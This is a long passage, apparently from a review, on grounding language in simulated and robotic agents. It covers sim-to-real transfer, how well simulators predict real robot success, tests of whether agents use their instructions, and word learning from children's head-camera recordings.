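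In Baik and Lee's experiments, a robot trained in varied simulations did better in physical settings new to both than a model trained on real demonstrations from one kitchen. The simulation-trained robot completed about 70% of attempts at five tasks in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, but only 38% in a physical mock kitchen. The physical kitchen wasn't a copy of a simulated one, so this isn't a clean measurement of the gap between simulation and reality. A π0.5 model that had trained on 200 real demonstrations per task in that same mock kitchen did better there. But it completed only 3 of 60 attempts in a pantry and none of 20 in a real home, compared with 26 and 9 for the robot trained in simulation.

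Simulated demonstrations can also be cheap enough to make up for being less useful than real ones. Tian and colleagues found that training on fewer than 1,600 simulated demonstrations worked as well as training on 200 real ones on four tasks, when the simulation was well aligned with the real set-up. At their price of under 0.3 cents each, 1,600 would cost less than five dollars. They also pretrained a network with the same design as π0 entirely on simulated robot data. After further training for particular tasks, it performed about as well as the official π0.

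Mixing the two sources lets a robot practise in simulation without forgetting the real demonstrations. In the drawer experiment, practice by reinforcement learning left success unchanged at 8 out of 10, but the arm moved more directly. It no longer turned before pushing, a habit it had copied from the people who steered it. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports larger gains for RL-Co, which uses real demonstrations to constrain the robot's practice in simulation. RL-Co raised real-world success by 24% and 20%.

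### Words, routes and movements

These arms are good evidence that motor skills can carry over from simulation, but much weaker evidence that word meanings can, because their networks had already learned from large collections of text and images. In *MolmoB0T*, increasing the kinds of object in training from 10 to 100 improved picking in simulation, but on the real arm the benefit soon levelled off. The arm also picked up kinds of object it had not trained on about as well as familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the pretrained model supplied this knowledge. The agent that learned "not" in a 3D room had no pretrained model, and it needed many more words.

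Other projects separate words and movements more deliberately. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) describes GraspVLA, which learned to grasp from a billion simulated frames while also training on internet data that marks where things are in pictures. This combination let it grasp new categories of object.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave its movement network no words. The network receives camera images and a point in space where the gripper should make contact. It learned from 23 hours of real demonstrations, with simulation used for testing. The robot picked up 83% of objects when a person chose the point and 81% when a pretrained model chose it from a written request. A robot can therefore follow "pick up the red mug" even if the network controlling its arm has not learned what "mug" means.

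Some words, such as "gently", are harder to separate from movement. *Tacinf* (2026) uses simulation alone to adapt a pretrained model to instructions to grip firmly or gently, then compares the real robot's grip force with the force requested. This tests "gently" better than checking whether a milk carton ends up in the right place, since a robot can put the carton there while ignoring the word. *VLaRL* (2026) uses a model tuned on real demonstrations to handle the instruction, and trains a second network in simulation to correct the first model's movements using a force sensor.

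Navigation provides better evidence about whether word meanings transfer. In Coda, standard software drove the robot, and the agent matched the instruction with what it saw. A typical route involved about five choices with three or four options each, so the robot would seldom have reached the goal by choosing at random. Anderson and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn in simulation how words relate to the world and apply this in a real place. They are probably right, but they didn't run the robot without instructions, as the SIMA and Playroom researchers did with their agents, so we can't tell how often it would have arrived just by following the most obvious corridor.

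Retraining on the car-like robot changed only the part of the network that chooses actions. The parts that process the instruction and relate it to the picture stayed as they were after simulation. Any understanding of directions the robot had therefore came from the simulator and from word representations learned from text, although its low score suggests it had little.

*Towards Making Virtual Human-Robot Interaction a Reality* (Higgins, Kebe and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a more direct test of word learning. People wearing virtual-reality headsets would describe the food on a kitchen counter to a simulated robot, which could ask questions such as "Is this object also an apple?" A second group would then tell the simulated robot what to pack for lunch, and a third would do the same with a physical robot and real food.

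The robot would learn by placing descriptions and camera images in a shared space, so that a description ends up close to the thing it describes. For each example, training would reduce

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.4, 0)

where a might be the description "a mug", p an image of a mug and n an image of a bottle, and d is the distance between two of them. If the description is 0.3 from the mug and 0.5 from the bottle, the loss is 0.2, and training continues to push them apart. The loss reaches zero once the bottle is at least 0.4 further away than the mug.

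Higgins and colleagues expected the physical robot to need some extra lessons with real food, but far fewer than a robot that had never trained in virtual reality. Counting the lessons each robot needed would show how much of the vocabulary had carried over. The paper is a proposal without results, and it is unclear whether the group completed the study.

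## Can a simulator predict how well a language-following robot will do?

MolmoBot learned in simulation and then worked on a real arm. A simulator can also be used to predict how well an already trained robot will do in the real world. The robot's policy, often trained on real data alone, stays fixed while the simulator tests it. This is useful because comparing eight policies on a real robot would take a laboratory hundreds of trials.

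The 2020 office experiment measured how much worse one navigation agent did on a real robot than in simulation, but testing one agent can't show whether the simulator would have picked the better of two. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by coding agents, reports that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in a simulator also work on the robot.

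### Three standards of prediction

Suppose three policies succeed in 50, 30 and 10% of real trials, and in 80, 60 and 40% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and its scores correlate perfectly with the real ones, but each score is 30 points too high. A laboratory could use this simulator to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough to deploy.

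Spearman's correlation measures agreement on the ranking alone:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's place in the simulated ranking and its place in the real one. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation, r, also depends on how far apart the scores are. It is 1 only if the simulated scores, plotted against the real ones, lie on a rising straight line. If the simulator had given 90, 85 and 20%, ρ would still be 1, but r would be 0.90.

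Accurate absolute scores don't guarantee the right ranking either. If three policies score 50, 48 and 46% in real tests, and 46, 48 and 50% in the simulator, no score is off by more than four points, but the order is reversed. This mistake matters little because the policies perform almost equally well. Some researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each ranking mistake by the difference between the two policies' real success rates. In this example it is 0.03, on a scale where 0 is best. The measure comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that Xuanlin Li and colleagues tuned in 2024 to copy particular real robot tests.

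### Testing robots in generated video

The highest correlation between simulated and real results comes from the world model in *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Each episode starts from the first camera images of a real test. The policy chooses a movement based on the images and the instruction, the world model generates the next images, and this repeats for 30 seconds. The study ran eight policies through 4,186 episodes and used GPT-4o to score the videos. The scores correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970) with the leaderboard of RoboArena, which ranks policies by real trials at many sites.

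The scoring method accounts for part of this. GPT-4o awarded 0 to 5 points for progress, giving partial credit if, for example, the object vanished from the video after the robot touched it. With plain success rates, r falls to 0.901, and because there are only eight policies, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.98. The leaderboard scores and the simulated scores are also on different scales, so neither correlation shows whether absolute success rates agree.

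Automatic scoring adds errors of its own. Li and colleagues cite a test in which the best of 13 automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on robot videos, where guessing would give 0.5. These errors can largely average out over hundreds of episodes, as they did for the network that imitated the Playroom's raters, but only if they affect all policies about equally.

RoboWorld tests whether a robot follows its instruction. Its world model receives the robot's movements but not the instruction, so if the robot reaches for the wrong object in the generated video, the error comes from its policy. In one example, a policy chose the wrong object both in the video and on the real robot.

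Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and the correlation (r) was still 0.970. But they compared these scores with the same leaderboard from ordinary settings, because nobody had tested the robots in the places shown in the edited images. The result shows that the simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery, but not whether the same would be true of robots in a real mine.

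Google DeepMind tested its own robot policies in a similar way, using a version of its video generator Veo trained further on robot data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were reworded, misspelt ("put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag") or in Spanish. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted success rates lower than the real ones.

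They then took the best version and changed the scene by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. Predicted and real success correlated at 0.86 across these kinds of change, and the predictions were again too low. This figure describes one policy under a handful of conditions, so it can't be compared directly with RoboWorld's 0.989 for eight policies. The simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most. In the videos, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a banana, a more familiar object, which may explain the drop.

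The video can also be wrong. In one episode, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the results.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a much smaller world model for each of several tasks, using about 600 real recordings per task, which one person can collect in six hours. They tested four types of policy, at the end of training and at earlier stages, from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks. They report strong correlations between simulated and real scores, with simulated scores slightly too high on three of the tasks. Including partly trained policies makes a strong correlation easier to get, because they are usually much worse than finished ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about language, because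 each task has a single goal, such as sweeping a pile into a tray, and two of the four types of policy normally take no instructions.

### Simulated copies of real rooms

Other groups copy the real setting into a conventional physics simulator. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn a 360-degree photograph of a room into a simulated room with objects a robot can handle. They tested four types of policy on setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth, with familiar and unfamiliar rooms and objects. They ran 100 simulated and 20 real trials of each combination, and the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91.

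However, the simulated policies seem to have been trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and the real ones on 50 real demonstrations. The 0.91 therefore shows that the same types of policy do well in simulation and reality, not that the simulator can predict a particular trained robot's score.

The simulator ranks the four types well. Averaged over the three tasks, their order is the same in simulation and reality at every level of difficulty, apart from one tie. The absolute scores are much less reliable. In an unfamiliar room, one type succeeded with the tableware in 54% of simulated trials and 25% of real ones. With both room and objects unfamiliar, another type scored 51% in simulation and 85% in reality on tableware, but 50% in simulation and 35% in reality on cloth. Because the correlation uses averages over tasks, such opposite errors partly cancel.

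Lu and colleagues ran the same navigation system, unchanged, in simulation and the real world, where it had to search a home for a named object. It succeeded in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones. These results are encouraging, but 20 attempts in each setting are too few to rule out a much larger gap.

The closest match in absolute scores is in *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which calibrated a simulator to a two-armed robot, its cameras and seven tabletop tasks. For each of six vision-language-action models, average success rates in simulation and reality were within 4.5 percentage points of each other. Again, the simulated and real versions of each model were trained separately. Three of the six models also failed almost every time in both settings, so their simulated and real scores were bound to be close.

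### The same policies in three simulators

All these groups tested simulators they had built themselves. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a better guide to what a laboratory can expect from an existing simulator. It compares three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five vision-language-action models and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the object positions, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. They ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The table gives the rank correlation ρ between simulation and reality.

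| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These are far below RoboWorld's 0.970, and they vary with the disturbance. VLA-Arena ranked the five models perfectly when the wording changed, but when the appearance changed, it ranked the actual best model fourth and the actual worst second.

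Single entries in the table are rough, though. A random ordering of five models has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one, so among 11 entries there is about a 9% chance of at least one perfect score by luck. The real ranking is also uncertain, because it rests on about 45 real trials per model for each disturbance, which leaves a margin of error of around 15 percentage points on each success rate.

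A simulator can also rank the models correctly and still mislead researchers about what causes failures. The study rates how much each disturbance hurts a model, from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most. Rewording averaged 0.24 on the real robot, 0.03 in VLA-Arena and 0.47 in REALM. A researcher using VLA-Arena would conclude that rewording hardly matters, while one using REALM would overestimate its harm, relative to the other disturbances, by about a factor of two.

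Training each model on ten demonstrations per task in REALM before testing raised the average ρ from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20 demonstrations, however, the simulator reproduced the real pattern of failures less well than with none. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to each task and become less sensitive to the wording of the instructions. The extra training also means that the model tested in the simulator differs slightly from the one on the robot.

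### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, accept that simulated scores are biased and measure the bias. Their method, SureSim, requires some trials that researchers run twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. In its simplest form, it estimates real performance as

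estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds with 80% of 2,000 simulated objects. On 60 objects tested both ways, it succeeds with 75% in simulation and 50% on the real robot. Subtracting this 25-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 55%. The estimate is higher than the 50% measured on the robot because those 60 objects were slightly harder than average in simulation.

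The correction removes the bias, but it also adds uncertainty because it comes from only 60 pairs. If Y is the real score in a trial and F the simulated one, the variance of their difference is

Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2Cov(Y, F)

The simulator helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores has a lower variance than the real scores alone, Var(Y). If both scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. More simulated trials can't make up for a weak correlation, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the correction for the gap between simulated and real scores.

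Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and with 60 paired trials, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. The second policy, a version of π0, followed instructions to put a named object into a box. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim reduced the real trials needed by over 20%.

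Without one of the four starting positions, the π0 correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. That position was harder than the others in both simulation and reality, which means much of the earlier correlation came from the simulator getting this difference right. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble.

These correlations are across individual situations for one policy, whereas RoboWorld's 0.989 is across policies, each averaged over hundreds of episodes. A simulator can rank policies well but still predict poorly whether a robot will pick up a particular cup. SureSim gives an absolute success rate with a valid margin of error even when the simulator is poor, though the margin is then no narrower than it would be without the simulator.

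### Scores from gridworlds and stylised rooms

The simulators that predict well do so because their makers matched them to a particular real setting. RoboWorld trained its world model on recordings of the same robot set-up that RoboArena uses. Badithela and colleagues covered their simulated table with the texture of the real one and adjusted the lighting until the policy did as well as possible. SIMPLER, whose makers had matched it to other tests, had the lowest average of the three simulators, though the researchers ran it on only seven of the nine tasks.

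None of these studies tests whether scores in a gridworld or a stylised room predict performance on a robot. Their correlations are therefore not evidence that a BabyAI score can predict how well an agent will do on a robot, or even which of two agents will do better.

A policy trained in BabyAI can't control a robot arm, because it takes number codes as input and outputs grid moves. Researchers could compare pretrained models instead, since one model can both play the text version of BabyAI and interpret instructions for a robot. They could give ten models the same instructions in both settings, use the same software to move the arm each time, and measure whether the models that follow instructions better in the grid also do so with the robot.

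## What does success in a simulated world show about understanding language?

A simulated score can be good evidence about language even if it is a poor guide to a robot's performance, depending on what one concludes from it. The pencil agent's success with its 56 words might support three different conclusions: that a learner can acquire word meanings by seeing and acting, that this agent understands its words, or that children learn words in a similar way.

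The first conclusion needs the least evidence, because one success is enough to show that something is possible, as long as the researchers haven't built in the answer. The pencil agent is therefore good evidence that a learner can pick up "blue" this way, while SIMA 2 is poor evidence because it was pretrained. Failures prove much less, as the 59-word experiment with reward alone showed.

Researchers can conclude that an agent understands its words only if they define "understands" and rule out other ways the agent could have scored well. Conclusions about children also need evidence from children. The shape-bias experiment, for example, showed one way a learner could come to favour shape, but it did not show that children come to favour it in the same way.

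### Scoring well without the words

BabyAI's easiest level puts a single object in the room, so an agent that ignores the instruction and walks up to whatever it finds will always succeed. In a realistic kitchen, an agent can also succeed without using the instruction, though less obviously. If the instruction is "put the mug in the bowl" and there is only a mug and a bowl on the table, that is almost the only sensible thing to do.

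The simplest way to test whether an agent relies on language is to remove its instructions. SIMA 1's scores in No Man's Sky suggest that it could have achieved about a third of its successes there without language. But an agent that has always trained with instructions may fail without them only because the input is unfamiliar.

Swapping the words in an instruction tests whether the agent uses them. Suppose a room contains a pencil and a fork, and the agent reaches the pencil 90% of the time when told "pencil". If it uses the word, it should reach the fork about as often when told "fork" in the same room. An agent that always heads for the nearer object will go to the same one both times. The misleading instructions in León and colleagues' negation test exposed a similar failure, which scores on correct instructions alone would have hidden.

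Tests of longer instructions need matched distractors, which are wrong objects that each differ from the target in one respect. For the pink striped ladder, these would include a striped ladder in another colour, which Hermann and colleagues' example left out. An agent that ignores one of the three words is left with two candidates and will choose wrongly about half the time. Its mistakes will all involve the same distractor, so researchers can tell which word it ignored.

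An agent could still pass these tests by memorising whole phrases, so researchers also hold some phrases out of training, as the Playroom group did with orange ducks. An agent that passes all of these tests has grounded its words, at least in the weak sense. Many published systems have not been tested even this thoroughly.

### An audit of 105 papers

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on agents that use language to act, mostly robots and simulated agents built on pretrained models. They first asked what language is used for in each system, which can be several things at once, and then looked for evidence that it actually serves those purposes.

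| Role of language | What the words do | Papers | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Set the task | 21 | Change the task description, but keep the scene and the agent's abilities the same |
| Embodied representation | Record the state of the world for later decisions | 76 | Check the record against the scene, then alter it and see whether the agent acts differently |
| Action orchestration | Choose and order skills the agent already has | 68 | Keep the skills the same and change how the agent selects them |
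| Grounding regulation | Use new evidence to change later behaviour | 52 | Trace the evidence through to a later attempt |
| Execution coupling | Feed directly into the production of movement | 62 | Disturb the signal that comes from the words and leave the rest alone |

In 85 of the 105 papers (81%), a matched comparison separated the claimed role of language from its main rival explanation. Each comparison rules out one alternative to one claim, so the 81% is not the share of successes that language explains. A robot may also do better because of improved vision, more training data or a better controller. For example, changing the part of the robot model CogACT that produces movements substantially changed its success rate, although the part that handles images and words stayed the same.

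Only 30 papers (29%) showed an agent observing the result of an action, revising its plan and then acting differently. A revised plan alone is weaker evidence, because the agent may never use it. An agent's written record of the world can also be wrong. The Statler system, for example, keeps such a record but may update it after attempting an action without checking that the action worked. If the robot drops a cup on the way to a box, the record could list the cup as being in the box.

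These percentages describe only the papers in the audit. Guo and colleagues chose papers in which they could trace a path from words to behaviour, one author did most of the coding, and they didn't rerun any experiments. They also point out that a check against a simulator's records shows only that the agent's words fit the world as its designers modelled it.

### The ceiling on what a word can mean

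An agent can learn only the distinctions its world contains, even if it uses every word correctly. In the 3D room where Hill and colleagues' agent lifted toys, lifting was much the same for every object. For people, "lift" involves weight, grip and effort, and they know that lifting a sofa takes two people. The agent could score 100% on "lift" without learning any of this, because no episode depends on it.

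Two words that always have the same effects in a simulated world will be synonyms to the agent. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* gives the example of "push" and "shove", which can involve the same movement but differ in force and speed. An agent cannot tell them apart in a simulation that does not model force.

This limit can affect even words for appearance. Hermann and colleagues' agent applied "larger" and "smaller" almost perfectly to new shapes, but applied "lighter" and "darker" less reliably to new colours. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* suggests that people learn these words partly by watching sunlight and shadow change how things look, whereas the agent had only the colour values of pixels. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by adding changing light to the room.

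The limit on how much of a word's meaning can be learned in a simulated world varies by word, and designers can raise it by adding weight, friction or light. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) note in *Experience Grounds Language* that even a simple world can involve fairly abstract concepts, such as "mirroring" in a world of blocks.

Their main argument, however, is that language gets its meaning from shared experience of the physical and social world. They distinguish learners by what each can learn from: a small collection of text, the text of the internet, sights and sounds, action, and other people. For example, is an orange more like a baseball or a banana? A learner with only text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has handled all three also knows that an orange and a baseball feel similar to hold, and that an orange and a banana both have a peel and can be squashed.

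In 2020, Bisk and colleagues expected that even a learner with unlimited video would probably be unable to say whether a paper plate or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. Current language models can answer that sort of question without having thrown anything, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence of physical experience, if it ever was.

The tests that Bisk and colleagues proposed have remained more useful because they concern the task rather than the answers. If a learner can succeed without perception, its task doesn't teach language through perception. If someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, it isn't learning from action in the full sense. And unless its goal requires cooperation with a person, it isn't a social learner. BabyAI fails the second test because it allows only a handful of actions on a small grid,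 although Bisk and colleagues also mention it as a virtual world for embodied agents. Taken literally, the second test would exclude almost any computer simulation, so it makes more sense as a matter of degree.

The social requirement is harder to meet by adding detail to a room. Bisk and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone has painted "BULL" on a fence around a field. To understand the sign, a reader has to work out that somebody meant it as a warning and that the bull is on the other side. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) goes further and argues that only social interaction can give words a shared meaning. In the pencil room, the programmers settled the meaning of "pencil" in advance by deciding which objects would earn points. The agent learned their convention without having to work out what anybody meant.

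### Grounding without a body, and speech with something at stake

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, not even a simulated one. They define intelligence by four abilities: pursuing goals, predicting, understanding causes, and learning from experience. In their view, prediction doesn't need grounding. The other three need an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions, but that environment can be digital. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money, with a person carrying out any steps it can't.

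This argument and Bisk and colleagues' are largely about different things, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. An agent could therefore be intelligent by their definition and still have a poor understanding of the word "heavy". Their internet agent would, however, have all the experience it needed to understand words like "file", "link" or "delete". They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

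Others think that an agent must also have needs of its own. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* discusses the view of Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, that labels mean nothing to a system without such needs because it has no use for them. The pencil agent learns to walk to pencils only because doing so earns points, and it could learn any other word in place of "pencil" just as well.

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) tried to build such needs into a simulated agent. They distinguish between being able to produce language, using it for a task, and "linguistic agency", in which what an agent says affects whether it continues to exist. Their agent has a body that can deteriorate and die. It learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it, and takes its remaining life into account when choosing its words. When the researchers reset the body, the agent's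 words still affected the partner but no longer affected how long the agent survived.

Simple worlds are still useful for comparisons like this one, which nobody could run on a living speaker. The comparison doesn't settle the argument about meaning, though. Chen and Chen conclude that the agent has linguistic agency under their own definition, which six existing simulated systems also meet. A follower of Ziemke could reply that the agent's designers gave it the wish to survive, just as the pencil agent's designers gave it the points.

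### A language model trained in BabyAI

Models that have learned words such as "pencil" from text and images no longer need a simulated room for that, but they may still need one to learn how to act on the words they know. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) call this "functional grounding", which means aligning a model's use of words with how a particular environment works so that the model can predict and control what happens there.

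They used a text version of BabyAI and Flan-T5, a Google language model with 780 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. At each step the model receives the goal, a list of possible actions, its last two actions and its last three observations in words. It doesn't write a reply. Instead, the program calculates how likely the model would be to write each of the six commands, and turns these likelihoods into a policy:

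π(a) = p(a) / Σ p(b)

Here p(a) is the probability that the model would write command a, and the sum covers all the commands. Suppose the model gives "go" a probability of 0.2, and "forward" a probability of 0.1 after "go", so "go forward" gets 0.02. If "turn left" gets 0.01 and the other four commands add up to 0.01, the agent goes forward half the time and turns left a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole language model to make rewarded commands more likely.

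The tasks took place in one room with eight irrelevant objects, and included going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door. The model succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. After 1.5 million steps, a version with the same basic network but almost none of the pretraining was still below 20%, and BabyAI's original type of agent, which receives number codes instead of text, was at almost 40%. Knowing the language beforehand made learning much faster.

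Carta and colleagues then changed the words without any further training.

| What changed | Success of the trained model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns absent from training, such as "tree" | About the same as before | |
| Invented nouns and adjectives, such as "faze dax" | 13% lower | |
| A new pair of tasks: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 7% before training in BabyAI, 5% at random |
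| Synonyms for the actions, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 12% | 1% before training in BabyAI |
| Everything in French ("go to" tasks only) | 2% | 30% at random |

The agent can succeed with invented words without knowing what a "faze dax" is, because the same words appear in the goal and in the description of the room. It only has to match them and work out how to reach the object. Carta and colleagues interpret the result in much the same way. They conclude that the model has grounded the words for positions and distances, such as "in front" and "steps", and they expected the names of the objects not to matter.

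The synonyms are a harder test of meaning. If the model had learned what "go forward" does, and already knew from text that "move ahead" means much the same, it should have coped with the change, but its success fell by 87%. Training seems to have made particular strings of words more likely without teaching the model much about what they mean. The French result suggests the same, since the original model could translate simple sentences, but the trained one did far worse than chance. These tests used only two training runs, and a larger model might do better, as SIMA 2 did with French.

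Later work has raised scores but done less to answer this question. For example, the small model's near-perfect BabyAI score in *AgentGym-RL* doesn't show whether the model would still succeed if someone renamed the actions.

Simple worlds are well suited to testing whether a model can learn what words mean by acting, because researchers can give words meanings that no text contains. They could make "turn left" turn the agent right, or invent a verb whose meaning the agent can learn only by trying the action. The model's training on text would then not help, and might even interfere, so any success would have to come from acting. Carta and colleagues' invented words all named or described objects, so their experiment didn't test whether a model can learn words for actions this way.

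### Learning words from a child's recordings

A simulated room is a poor basis for conclusions about children, partly because it differs from the places where they grow up. Recordings from head-mounted cameras are much closer to what children experience. For the SAYCam collection, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) had infants wear such a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

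Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of these children, which is about 1% of the child's waking life over the period. It contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 written-out utterances. The network learns by association, much like CELL, but from whole frames of daily life instead of toys on a plain background. One part turns a frame into a list of numbers, another does the same for an utterance, and training brings the two lists closer together if the frame and utterance occurred at the same time. For each frame, it reduces

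L = −log [exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

where s is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, sⱼ is its similarity to each utterance in the batch, including its own, and τ is a constant. With τ at 0.07, a similarity of 0.3 to the right utterance and 0.2 to a single wrong one gives a loss of about 0.21. The loss shrinks as the gap between them widens.

In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. With pictures from the same child's recordings, it was right 61.6% of the time for 22 common words. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers trained the first network on randomly paired frames and utterances, its score fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This control serves the same purpose as swapping instructions, and it shows that the network learned from what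 people said when each frame was recorded.

The network scored only 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, and it got more than half the trials right for just 16 kinds. Some mistakes came from the particular child's experience. People mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. In a simulation, researchers could break that link by showing hands in other places, but a real learner has to rely on whatever it happens to experience next.

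Vong and colleagues conclude that a fairly general learner can begin to learn many word meanings from one child's experience, without built-in rules about what words are likely to mean. The evidence that this is possible is good, but they don't claim that children learn the same way. Unlike a child, their network learns from still frames and written words, goes over the same recordings many times and never acts.

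The most obvious criticism of the result was that it rested on one child. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with all three children in SAYCam, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. The best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 kinds of object in new video from the child whose data they had trained on. On the white-background pictures, the networks for two of the children were barely better than guessing, at 30% and 28%. Using about 3.5 times as much data from the first child raised the original score only from 61.6% to 63.2%.

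Vong and Lake think the children's scores differ because some children more often heard about things they could see. The order of the three scores matches the order of the number of frames that fit their utterances well, but with three children this would happen by chance one time in six.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network chose the right picture 81.6% of the time for 60 kinds of object, but its vision came from a separate network trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. When vision was learned only from the children's videos, scores were far lower at every amount of data. Much of the apparent difficulty of learning words was therefore difficulty in learning to see. The pencil agent also had to learn to see,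 but the computer graphics it saw were much easier to tell apart.

The recordings also show how unusual the language in a simulated room is. Only about 10% of the recorded utterances referred to something visible, according to an automatic rating, or perhaps 16% after correction against human judgements. Training on those utterances alone raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%. In the pencil room, every instruction describes something that is there, so the agent never has to ignore talk about yesterday or the shopping. Its success therefore can't explain how a child finds the few useful utterances.

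Networks trained on real recordings still learn differently from children. A one-year-old has been awake for about 4,000 hours, longer than all the video in the study, but recognises few of the 60 objects' names. Children's knowledge then grows rapidly over the next year, while the networks start learning from small amounts of data and improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's growing memory, attention and social skills may explain the difference.

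The pencil agent's learning sped up sharply, but this doesn't show that the agent resembles children more than networks trained on children's own experience do. The agent's curve follows one learner over time, whereas Frank and colleagues compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data.

Head-camera recordings also have gaps. Most of the larger collection was recorded inside homes, often those of high-income families, and each child in SAYCam had a psychologist as the main caregiver. Researchers also can't tell from the recordings what a child would have learned by doing something else. When a toddler picks up a ball and holds it close, the ball fills the picture, and a parent is likely to name it. The network benefits from that choice without having made it, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge. To find out how much such choices contribute to learning, researchers would have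 to change what the child does and keep everything else the same, which is practical only with a simulated child.
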